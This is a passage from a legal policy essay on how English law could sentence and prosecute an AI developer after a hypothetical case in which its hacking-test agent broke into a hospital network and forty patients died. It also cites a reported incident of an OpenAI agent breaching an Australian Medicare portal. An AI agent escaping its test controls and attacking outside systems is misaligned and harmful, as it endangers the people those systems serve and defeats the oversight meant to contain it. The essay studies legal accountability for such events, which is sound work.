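Under the sentencing guideline, courts should ordinarily make a publicity order in corporate manslaughter cases. By April 2017 they had made only seven, among 24 companies sentenced, according to Northumbria University. This is partly because the power did not cover offences committed before 15 February 2010.

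The first publicity order was made against Princes Sporting Club in 2013, after an 11-year-old girl fell from an inflatable and died. The judge also fined the company everything it owned (Mondaq's *The first publicity order*). The club had already stopped trading, so the notice can only have served as a warning to others. In 2014 the judge in the Mobile Sweepers case, in which a worker was crushed under a road-sweeping truck, drafted the order himself and named two local newspapers to publish it (SHP's *Upping the ante*). By then the firm's director had set up a new company, Owens Sweepers, which a notice about Mobile Sweepers would not have affected.

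Kingsley Napley's *Publicity Order and prison sentence in latest corporate manslaughter case* (2015) reports that the building firm Peter Mawson Ltd received a publicity order in 2015 after a man fell through a skylight. Another builder, Linley Developments, had to pay for an advertisement on the Construction Enquirer website throughout December after a retaining wall crushed a worker. According to SHP's *Corporate manslaughter firm ordered to publicise conviction*, this was the first order to use the trade press, and the site's pages get about 60,000 views a day.

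If an AI developer's system had killed forty hospital patients, the case would already be widely known. The Council recognises this problem and says a newspaper announcement may be unnecessary if a case is certain to get news coverage. For a famous company, a publicity order would be useful mainly for controlling wording and placement. News reports would carry the developer's own statement beside the verdict, and most readers would soon forget the details. Under an order, the developer would have to publish the court's account on its own website, and the judge could require any company comment to be kept separate from it. The order should normally ensure that shareholders learn of the conviction.

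A judge could go further and require a notice on the chatbot's login page, in each new model's documentation for a year, and in a letter to every business customer. Business customers would find the notice most useful because they have to decide whether to keep building on the developer's models. Other developers would also learn from the particulars if they explained that nobody had answered the safety staff's warnings or checked the seal on the test. The judge would have to leave out how the attack worked, since a detailed account could help the next attacker.

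Courts can make publicity orders only for corporate manslaughter. If an AI developer pleaded guilty to a safety offence and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charge, the court could not make one. An AI statute could fix this with one clause allowing publicity orders for every offence in the statute.

### Remedial orders

The power in section 9 of the 2007 Act looks far better suited to AI. A judge can order a convicted organisation to take specified steps to remedy the breach, anything that resulted from it and helped to cause the death, and any weakness in the organisation's safety policies, systems or practices that the breach seems to reveal. Only the prosecution can ask for such an order. It must propose the terms and consult the safety regulators it thinks appropriate, and the organisation can argue against the terms. The order must set a deadline and may require the organisation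 to send a regulator proof that it has complied. Failure to comply is again a crime with an unlimited fine.

Northumbria University found that no court had made a remedial order by April 2017. In the Cotswold Geotechnical case the prosecution raised the possibility, but the judge thought an order unnecessary because the Health and Safety Executive had already acted. Such orders are seldom needed because inspectors can ban a dangerous activity immediately, years before a manslaughter trial ends, and because nearly every defendant fixes the problem before sentencing to strengthen its case for a lower fine.

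An order for the developer might read like this in plain words:

- Within seven days, withdraw the model from every service the company runs, and stop using it inside the company except in sealed tests.
- Within seven days, stop offering the model for download, and warn everyone the company knows to have a copy.
- Do not connect any model that can break into computer networks to the internet during a test until someone outside the test team has checked the controls and signed for them.
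- Before releasing a more capable model, give an independent tester 30 days with it, and answer the tester's findings in writing.
- Within 30 days, name a director who must answer every written safety warning, and send the warnings and answers to the Health and Safety Executive every three months for two years.

The duty to answer warnings would be the easiest to defend in court. It corrects a weakness that the trial has exposed, any judge can understand it, and an inspector can see from the file whether the company has obeyed. A duty to check a test's controls has the same advantages.

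The 30 days of independent testing would cause more argument. A remedial order has to be specific enough to enforce, and a phrase like "more capable model" would lead to a dispute every time the developer changed anything. The prosecution could refer to scores on a named hacking test, but such tests go out of date within months. A judge without technical expertise would have to choose between experts, and the Health and Safety Executive, the obvious regulator to consult, has little experience of language models. Nothing in the Act stops prosecutors from also consulting the AI Security Institute. It is also unclear whether the Act allows a long-running duty. Section 9 covers "steps" that a company takes by a deadline, and a court might decide that adopting a testing policy is a step but testing every future model is not.

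An order to withdraw the model would probably achieve the least, because the developer would have stopped selling it long before a trial. Its replacements might have been trained on its output or built with the same methods, but an order against one named model would not cover them. If the model were still in use, hospitals and other customers might depend on it, and the judge would have to give them time to replace it.

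An order also binds only the convicted company. A judge could not sensibly tell the developer to recall every copy of a downloadable model. Warning the people who downloaded it could do some good, though the criminals among them will ignore the warning. No order will help the patients who have already died, so it is best to impose most of these terms before the trial. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector who thinks an activity involves a risk of serious injury can issue a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity immediately. A court's order might still be useful if the developer had refused to accept that its practices were wrong.

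### American probation and monitors

A US federal court can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years and make it set up a compliance programme, report regularly and open its books to unannounced inspections. If the company breaks the conditions, the judge can tighten them, lengthen the probation or resentence the company. Prosecutors can also make a company hire an independent monitor, usually a lawyer with a team of specialists, who works inside the company and reports on whether it is keeping its promises.

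TD Bank's guilty plea in October 2024 combined these measures. The bank admitted conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to prosecutors, it had left $18.3 trillion of transactions out of its automated monitoring over about six years, and criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. It agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to the Department of Justice, to accept a monitor for three years and to spend five years on probation. Penalties from its regulators brought the total to about $3 billion, and one regulator barred its American retail banks from growing beyond their existing size.

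The ban on growth is the part most worth copying. A fine is over once the company has paid it, but a limit on growth costs the company more each month until it fixes the problem. An AI developer could similarly be banned from training any model with more computing power than its largest existing one until a monitor was satisfied that its test environments were sealed and its warnings answered. A court could check this fairly easily, because large training runs need large data centres. The ban would hurt a developer far more than a £20 million fine, because its competitors would keep advancing. But if those competitors were more careless than the developer, the ban would put them in the lead.

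A monitor could partly solve the problem of expertise by hiring people who understand the models and can spend months studying them. An independent monitor would be harder to find, because most people who know how a leading developer trains its models work for one, used to work for one, or hope to. The company also pays the monitor and normally proposes the candidates, and the public rarely sees the monitor's reports. Companies complain of the cost, and in May 2025 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly and to cap their fees.

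Probation can also fail. In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, exploded and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of safety offences and of obstructing the investigation. In 2017 a judge fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed, and put it on probation for five years with a monitor. He also made it advertise its crimes on television and in newspapers. While it was on probation, its power lines started the Camp Fire of 2018, and it later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the probation ended in 2022, the judge then supervising it called the company a "continuing menace to California". He could hardly have closed it, because it provided an essential service. Governments that come to depend on an AI developer might find themselves in the same position.

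In English law, a serious crime prevention order is closer to probation than a remedial order is, though Parliament had organised crime in mind when it created it. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, the Crown Court can impose one on a convicted company for up to five years and provide for a monitor at the company's expense. Hacking is a listed qualifying crime, and a court may treat an unlisted crime such as corporate manslaughter as serious enough. The judge must have reason to think the order would protect the public by preventing the company's involvement in serious crime. That test fits a developer that let its agents break into networks better than one whose failure was carelessness.

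### Who bears the penalty

A company pays its fines out of money that would otherwise go to shareholders, staff or customers. By the time it pays, the directors who approved the AI system's release may have left, and shareholders who bought in after the release had no part in that decision. Defenders of corporate fines answer that shareholders profit when a company cuts corners, and that they can put pressure on the board. Some AI developers have a few large investors with board seats, and the argument is stronger for those investors than for millions of pension savers.

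In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee proposed a way round some of these problems. A convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for victims of crime instead of paying cash. Existing shareholders would each own a smaller part of the company, but it would keep the money it needed for wages and safety. This suits AI developers unusually well, because they tend to have high valuations and little spare cash. The only financial penalty in the 2007 Act is a fine, so Parliament would have to legislate to allow share issues.

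Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing wildfire claims that it put at $30 billion or more. Its civil settlement with the victims was worth $13.5 billion on paper, half of it in the company's shares. The victims' compensation therefore depended on the share price, and they did not recover the full value of their claims. The company's criminal fine for 84 wildfire deaths was about $3.5 million.

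A catastrophe could leave an AI developer unable to pay a fine, and British judges have often sentenced companies in that position. The court gave Cotswold Geotechnical ten years to pay its fine. Mobile Sweepers was fined £8,000 because it had only £12,000, and the judge said the fine would have been closer to £1 million for a firm with a larger turnover. Sterecycle, a waste company, was already in administration when it was tried over an explosion that killed a worker, and nobody appeared for it. Under the sentencing guideline, putting the offender out of business "may be an acceptable consequence".

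A large fine on a bankrupt developer would serve no purpose and might leave less for the victims, because the money would go to the government. If the judge orders compensation and the developer cannot pay both, compensation takes priority over the fine, but judges nearly always leave compensation to the civil courts. The sensible sentence would be a nominal fine with a publicity order.

A remedial order would matter most if the developer were insolvent, but it would also be weaker. The developer's most valuable assets would be its models, which a liquidator would sell to raise money for the creditors. An order against the old company would not bind the buyer, just as the conviction of Mobile Sweepers did not attach to Owens Sweepers. An AI statute should therefore let the court attach conditions to the model itself, so that any buyer would have to keep the safeguards.

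### Charges against individuals

When a fine cannot hurt the company enough, the threat to individuals becomes more important. Individuals cannot be accomplices to corporate manslaughter, but prosecutors can charge them with other offences in the same trial. Gross negligence manslaughter carries up to life imprisonment, and an offence under section 37 of the 1974 Act carries up to two years. A judge can also disqualify a person from acting as a director for up to 15 years if they are convicted of an offence connected with managing a company.

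Charges against a company and charges against individuals often interfere with each other. In 13 of the first 25 cases that ended in a company's conviction, prosecutors had also charged an individual with gross negligence manslaughter, but only two of those cases led to an individual's conviction for it, according to Northumbria University. Directors were more often convicted of a safety offence, which happened in ten of the 25 cases, and five cases ended in a director's disqualification.

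Prosecutors dropped many of the manslaughter charges against individuals in plea deals. Lion Steel, a company with about 140 employees, went on trial with three of its directors after a worker fell through a factory roof. Prosecutors had refused its offer to plead guilty if they dropped the case against the directors. During the trial, Judge Gilbart ruled in *R v Lion Steel* that two of the three had no case to answer on manslaughter. Prosecutors then accepted much the same deal, and the judge fined the company £480,000, payable over three years. Two firms in Northern Ireland, JMW Farms and J Murray & Son, also pleaded guilty, and the manslaughter cases against individuals went no further.

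This kind of bargain would appeal far more to an AI developer than to a steel firm. The developer could easily accept a £20 million fine, paid with its shareholders' money, to keep its chief executive out of the dock. Prosecutors should be wary of agreeing to it. At a small company, the penalty on the owner can be the only one that counts, as when the director of Mobile Sweepers had to pay £183,000 and the company £8,000. At a very large company, the penalty on an individual may also be the only one that counts, because the company is rich enough to absorb any fine within the guideline's ranges. A prison sentence like the 13 years given to one of Greenfeeds' owners would hurt an executive far more than such a fine would hurt the company.

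But convicting an executive would be much harder than it was at Greenfeeds. To prove gross negligence manslaughter, prosecutors would have to trace the deaths to the executive's own negligence. If that case fails, the case against the company can fail with it. After a mine near Swansea flooded and killed four men, the jury acquitted both the manager and MNS Mining, because the case against the company depended on what he had done.

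Section 37, which makes directors and managers answerable for a company's safety offence, is more promising, but "manager" covers fewer people than it seems to. In *Boal* (1992), a case on the same wording in a fire safety law, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of an assistant manager who had been in charge of Foyles, the London bookshop, while the manager was on holiday. It held that Parliament meant only people with real power over the company's policy and strategy. By that standard, the engineers who ran the hacking test in version 2 and the safety staff who wrote the warnings probably don't count as managers, but the head of research who approved the release in version 1 probably does.

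Personal liability might encourage executives not to read warnings. Section 37 reduces this incentive because it covers neglect as well as consent, so prosecutors can ask why an executive let safety memos stop at the level below him.

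## Prosecuting a developer based abroad

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so a British prosecutor would usually be charging a company whose staff, records and money are mostly abroad. Suppose the developer in the invented case trained the model, ran its tests and took every decision in California, and the hospital is still in England. An English court could try the company only if it had territorial jurisdiction, meaning that the events had the connection with England that the offence requires. The British offences differ in the connection they require.

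### How far each offence reaches

Under section 28 of the 2007 Act, whether the offence applies depends on where the victim suffered the fatal harm. The forty patients suffered theirs in England, so corporate manslaughter covers versions 1 and 2 even though the developer made all its mistakes in California. According to the official notes, the offence would still apply if a patient was injured in England and died in another country. The rule also excludes some cases with strong British connections. In an example from the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, a holiday company is not guilty of corporate manslaughter when failings at its British offices lead to a customer's death abroad. A London developer would likewise not be guilty if patients died because its agent shut down a hospital in Lyon.

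The Act does not limit the offence to companies "operating in the UK", although the guidance describes it that way. A Chinese developer that had never sold anything in Britain could commit the offence. A judge would still have to find a duty of care, but English courts normally apply English law to injuries suffered in England, so the developer could not escape liability by relying on its own country's law.

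An offence modelled on the Bribery Act would apply to a foreign developer if it did business in the United Kingdom. Section 7 of the Act covers British companies and any foreign company that carries on "a business, or part of a business" in the United Kingdom, wherever the bribery happens. Airbus is registered in the Netherlands and has its headquarters in France, but its deferred prosecution agreement in Britain covered bribery in countries such as Malaysia and Sri Lanka. Under official guidance quoted in Willkie's *Relevant Commercial Organization*, a foreign company needs a "demonstrable business presence" in Britain, and a London share listing or a British subsidiary is not enough on its own.

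A Californian developer that sells subscriptions to British hospitals would very probably meet this test. The offence would then cover version 2 as well as version 1, although the internal test was unrelated to those sales. But a developer that only publishes models for download, and has no British customers, might fail the test even if a criminal used its model to kill forty people in England. A parent company that sells through a British subsidiary would argue that the business belongs to the subsidiary.

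The Act sets no territorial rule for the fraud offence, but Clyde & Co's *Failure to prevent fraud guidance published by UK Government* (2024) explains that the Home Office guidance requires a "UK nexus". Part of the fraud must have taken place in the United Kingdom, or the gain or loss must have occurred there. Dechert quotes a passage under which prosecutors could charge an overseas company if someone acting for it targeted victims in Britain. An AI offence with this rule would cover versions 1 and 2, because the hospital and its patients are in England. Version 3 is less certain because, as Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Publishes Guidance on Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2024) points out, the loss must be actual and not just intended. If the hospital's engineers stopped the attack in time, prosecutors might have to persuade a court that commands sent from a Californian server were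 acts in England.

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes a company guilty of its senior managers' crimes, also applies to foreign companies. The exception for conduct abroad applies only if all the conduct happened outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same things itself. The rule therefore follows the territorial reach of the underlying crime, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *The UK Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026).

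The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers an attack from abroad on a computer in England. In version 2, if the head of research in California learned that the agent was inside the hospital's network and ordered the test to continue, an English court could therefore try both him and the company. In version 1 the manager's likely crime is supplying a hacking tool, and because he approved the release in California, a court would have to decide whether enough of the crime took place in England. In *Sheppard* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had posted racist material on a Californian server, because they had done a substantial part of the crime from England. The manager, by contrast, acted in California, and the tool was used in England.

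The exception mainly protects a foreign company whose manager is British. The 1990 Act covers some hacking by British citizens abroad, so an English court might try a British manager who broke into a Californian rival's network for his employer, but the company would not be liable. According to the official notes, which Mondaq quotes, liability "will not attach to an organisation based and operating overseas" merely because the manager is a British citizen.

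Prosecutors would most want a health and safety charge in reserve, but it is the hardest to bring against a developer based abroad. The Health and Safety at Work Act extends to Great Britain and some offshore work, and has no rule like section 28 of the corporate manslaughter Act. Its section 3 governs how an employer conducts its "undertaking", and a company whose whole undertaking is in California could argue that it owes no duty under the Act. Prosecutors would reply that the patients faced the risk in England. If they lost that argument, they could not fall back on a safety charge when the manslaughter case looked weak.

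### Serving the company and getting its records

Jurisdiction is of little use until prosecutors have served the court papers on the developer. They can usually do this at its London office, if it has one. Otherwise they can arrange service abroad, but under the Crime (International Co-operation) Act 2003 a summons served abroad does not oblige the recipient to comply. If a company has been properly served in England and does not appear, the Crown Court can enter a not guilty plea for it and proceed with the trial. Judges might be much less willing to do this if the company had only received papers in California.

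The company that prosecutors can easily reach may not be the one at fault. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, prosecutors can charge more than one company in a group if gross failings in each separately contributed to the death. A British subsidiary that sold subscriptions and never saw the safety staff's warnings probably has no gross failings of its own.

Getting the test records would be even harder. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office met executives of KBR Inc, an American engineering company, in London and handed one of them a notice demanding documents the company held abroad. The Supreme Court quashed the notice in 2021. It held that Parliament had not empowered the Office to make a foreign company like KBR, which had never carried on business in Britain, produce documents held overseas. A developer with a large London office might have less protection, but prosecutors could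 not count on that.

They would otherwise have to ask the American authorities for help under a treaty, which often takes many months. Since October 2022 a faster agreement has let British investigators with a court order obtain data directly from American technology companies. The two governments designed it for users' data, so in version 1 it might produce the criminal's conversations with the model, provided that he was not American. But it bars British investigators from targeting American companies, and it covers only crimes that carry at least three years in prison, whereas corporate manslaughter carries only a fine. The agreement could therefore help to convict the hacker without giving prosecutors any of the developer's internal test results.

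Section 243 of the 2026 Act lets ministers make regulations to carry out new agreements on sharing information for law enforcement. Such an agreement would help if the FBI already had the developer's logs. A Chinese developer would be harder to prosecute, since a 2018 Chinese law forbids organisations in China to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without official approval.

### Extradition and fines

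Extradition means arresting a person and handing them over, so a company cannot be extradited. Britain could ask the United States to extradite an executive charged with gross negligence manslaughter, since California also punishes some negligent killings. It would have to send evidence against that executive personally, most of which would be in California. An executive accused only of a safety offence under section 37 probably could not be extradited, because American law has no close equivalent with a long enough sentence. Even so, an executive facing charges in England would risk arrest by travelling there. Britain has no extradition treaty with China, and China does not extradite its own citizens.

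A convicted developer with few British assets might refuse to pay its fine. American courts do not enforce other countries' criminal penalties, and California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines. In October 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering a request for information. 4chan's lawyer said the site would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

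English courts could still enforce a fine against the developer's British bank accounts, its shares in a British subsidiary and the debts British customers owed it. These might cover a fine of several hundred million pounds if the company had large British sales, but would raise almost nothing from a company that gives its models away. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance warns that charging an insolvent company can be "academic" and that prosecutors should consider the public expense. Prosecutors might reason similarly about a rich company whose money is out of reach, although the guidance also allows prosecution to mark the seriousness of the offence.

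### A breach that nobody reported as a crime

The Australian case over the Medicare breach stopped well before any of these problems arose. Territorial jurisdiction was not the main obstacle, because Australia's Criminal Code covers computer crimes committed abroad if at least part of the result occurs in Australia, and the hacked portal was Australian. Prosecuting a foreign company that acted entirely abroad requires the Attorney-General's consent, but there is no sign that anyone asked for it.

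Ministers at first treated a prosecution as possible. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A taskforce was to consider whether the government should refer the incident to the police. Services Australia, which OpenAI had emailed, reported the breach to the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The directorate is an intelligence agency that helps defend government networks and does not bring prosecutions.

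In October, independent MP Kate Chaney raised the matter at a parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police replied in early November that nobody had formally reported a crime, that it had not begun an investigation and that it saw no need for further action "at this stage".

Not investigating may have been a sensible use of police time, since the breach did little direct harm. But the police statement did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law. Without an investigation, nobody used police powers to demand its records, and the government relied heavily on what the company chose to provide. OpenAI said it was giving the affected organisations technical information. By the time the police replied, the government had put its effort into a policy review and new legislation.

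The police would investigate forty deaths in an English hospital. In version 2, though, they might spend months looking for a human hacker unless the developer told them that its own AI agent was responsible.

### Market access, reports and evaluators

A government has more power over a foreign developer that wants to sell in its country, because it can attach conditions to those sales without help from an American court. Australia's planned standards would work this way. Information Age reports that ministers also want AI companies to train models in Australia, because they think this would give the authorities "access and influence". Police and regulators could then reach the company's staff, computers and logs in Australia.

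Britain has part of such a system. Section 248 of the 2026 Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services, including those that are provided from abroad but have links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users. Ofcom could then impose penalties. It could also use its existing powers to ask a court to make payment firms and internet providers stop dealing with a service, which would worry a developer much more than a fine it could ignore.

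However, the power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for a list of "priority offences", which did not include hacking when Parliament passed the 2023 Act. The power also would not suit version 2, because the agent was part of an internal test and not a service for customers. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already laid draft regulations.

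Control over market access gives the government limited leverage. A developer that publishes free models has few sales to lose. Excluding a leading model would harm the hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and the developer would know this. The American government might also retaliate on behalf of its companies.

Britain could solve some of a prosecutor's problems in advance by setting conditions for selling AI models there. The EU's AI Act already requires foreign providers of most general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the model's technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. A British law could require a similar representative, who would also have to accept court papers and hold copies of safety tests and incident logs.

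Prompt incident reporting matters even more, since Services Australia learned who was responsible only from OpenAI's email. If the law also required developers to let in outside evaluators, the government would have its own record of what a model could do and what the developer had been told. Evaluators based in Britain could give evidence in an English court. Parliament may have to create these duties before it creates a catastrophe offence, since a prosecution without them would rely on records that the defendant controlled.

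A developer that ignores a criminal fine might also ignore a reporting duty. But a missed report is easy to prove, and a regulator could restrict the company's sales within weeks, whereas a manslaughter case would take years. The threat of restricted sales would not work on a developer that does not care about the British market, but the criminal offences would have little practical effect on it either.

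### What an American offence would change

An American prosecutor could subpoena a Californian developer's records, serve the company at its headquarters and collect any fine, but would struggle to find a crime to charge. In September 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress that people who had "created something lawfully" should not be punished because a criminal then changed it, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner. That reasoning would protect the developer in version 1, whose model a criminal had downloaded and altered. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke the criminal law, but had no plans to regulate the industry.

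The senators from both parties who pressed that autumn for civil and criminal liability wanted it to cover users of advanced models as well as their makers. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents, Law360 reported. An American offence of this kind could also help British prosecutors. It would give the FBI grounds to collect a developer's records, which it could then share with Britain. It would also make it easier to extradite an executive to Britain, because extradition normally requires that the conduct be a serious crime in both countries.

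Much would depend on whether the offence covered victims abroad. American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise. Congress would need to make clear that the offence covers a decision taken in California even if the patients die in England.

With a clear statute, American prosecutors would probably lead the case, since they could obtain the evidence first. The British authorities might then join a shared settlement instead of going to trial, as they did with Airbus. The families could end up with the developer admitting an American offence about the misuse of AI, when they had wanted an English jury to decide whether it was guilty of manslaughter.
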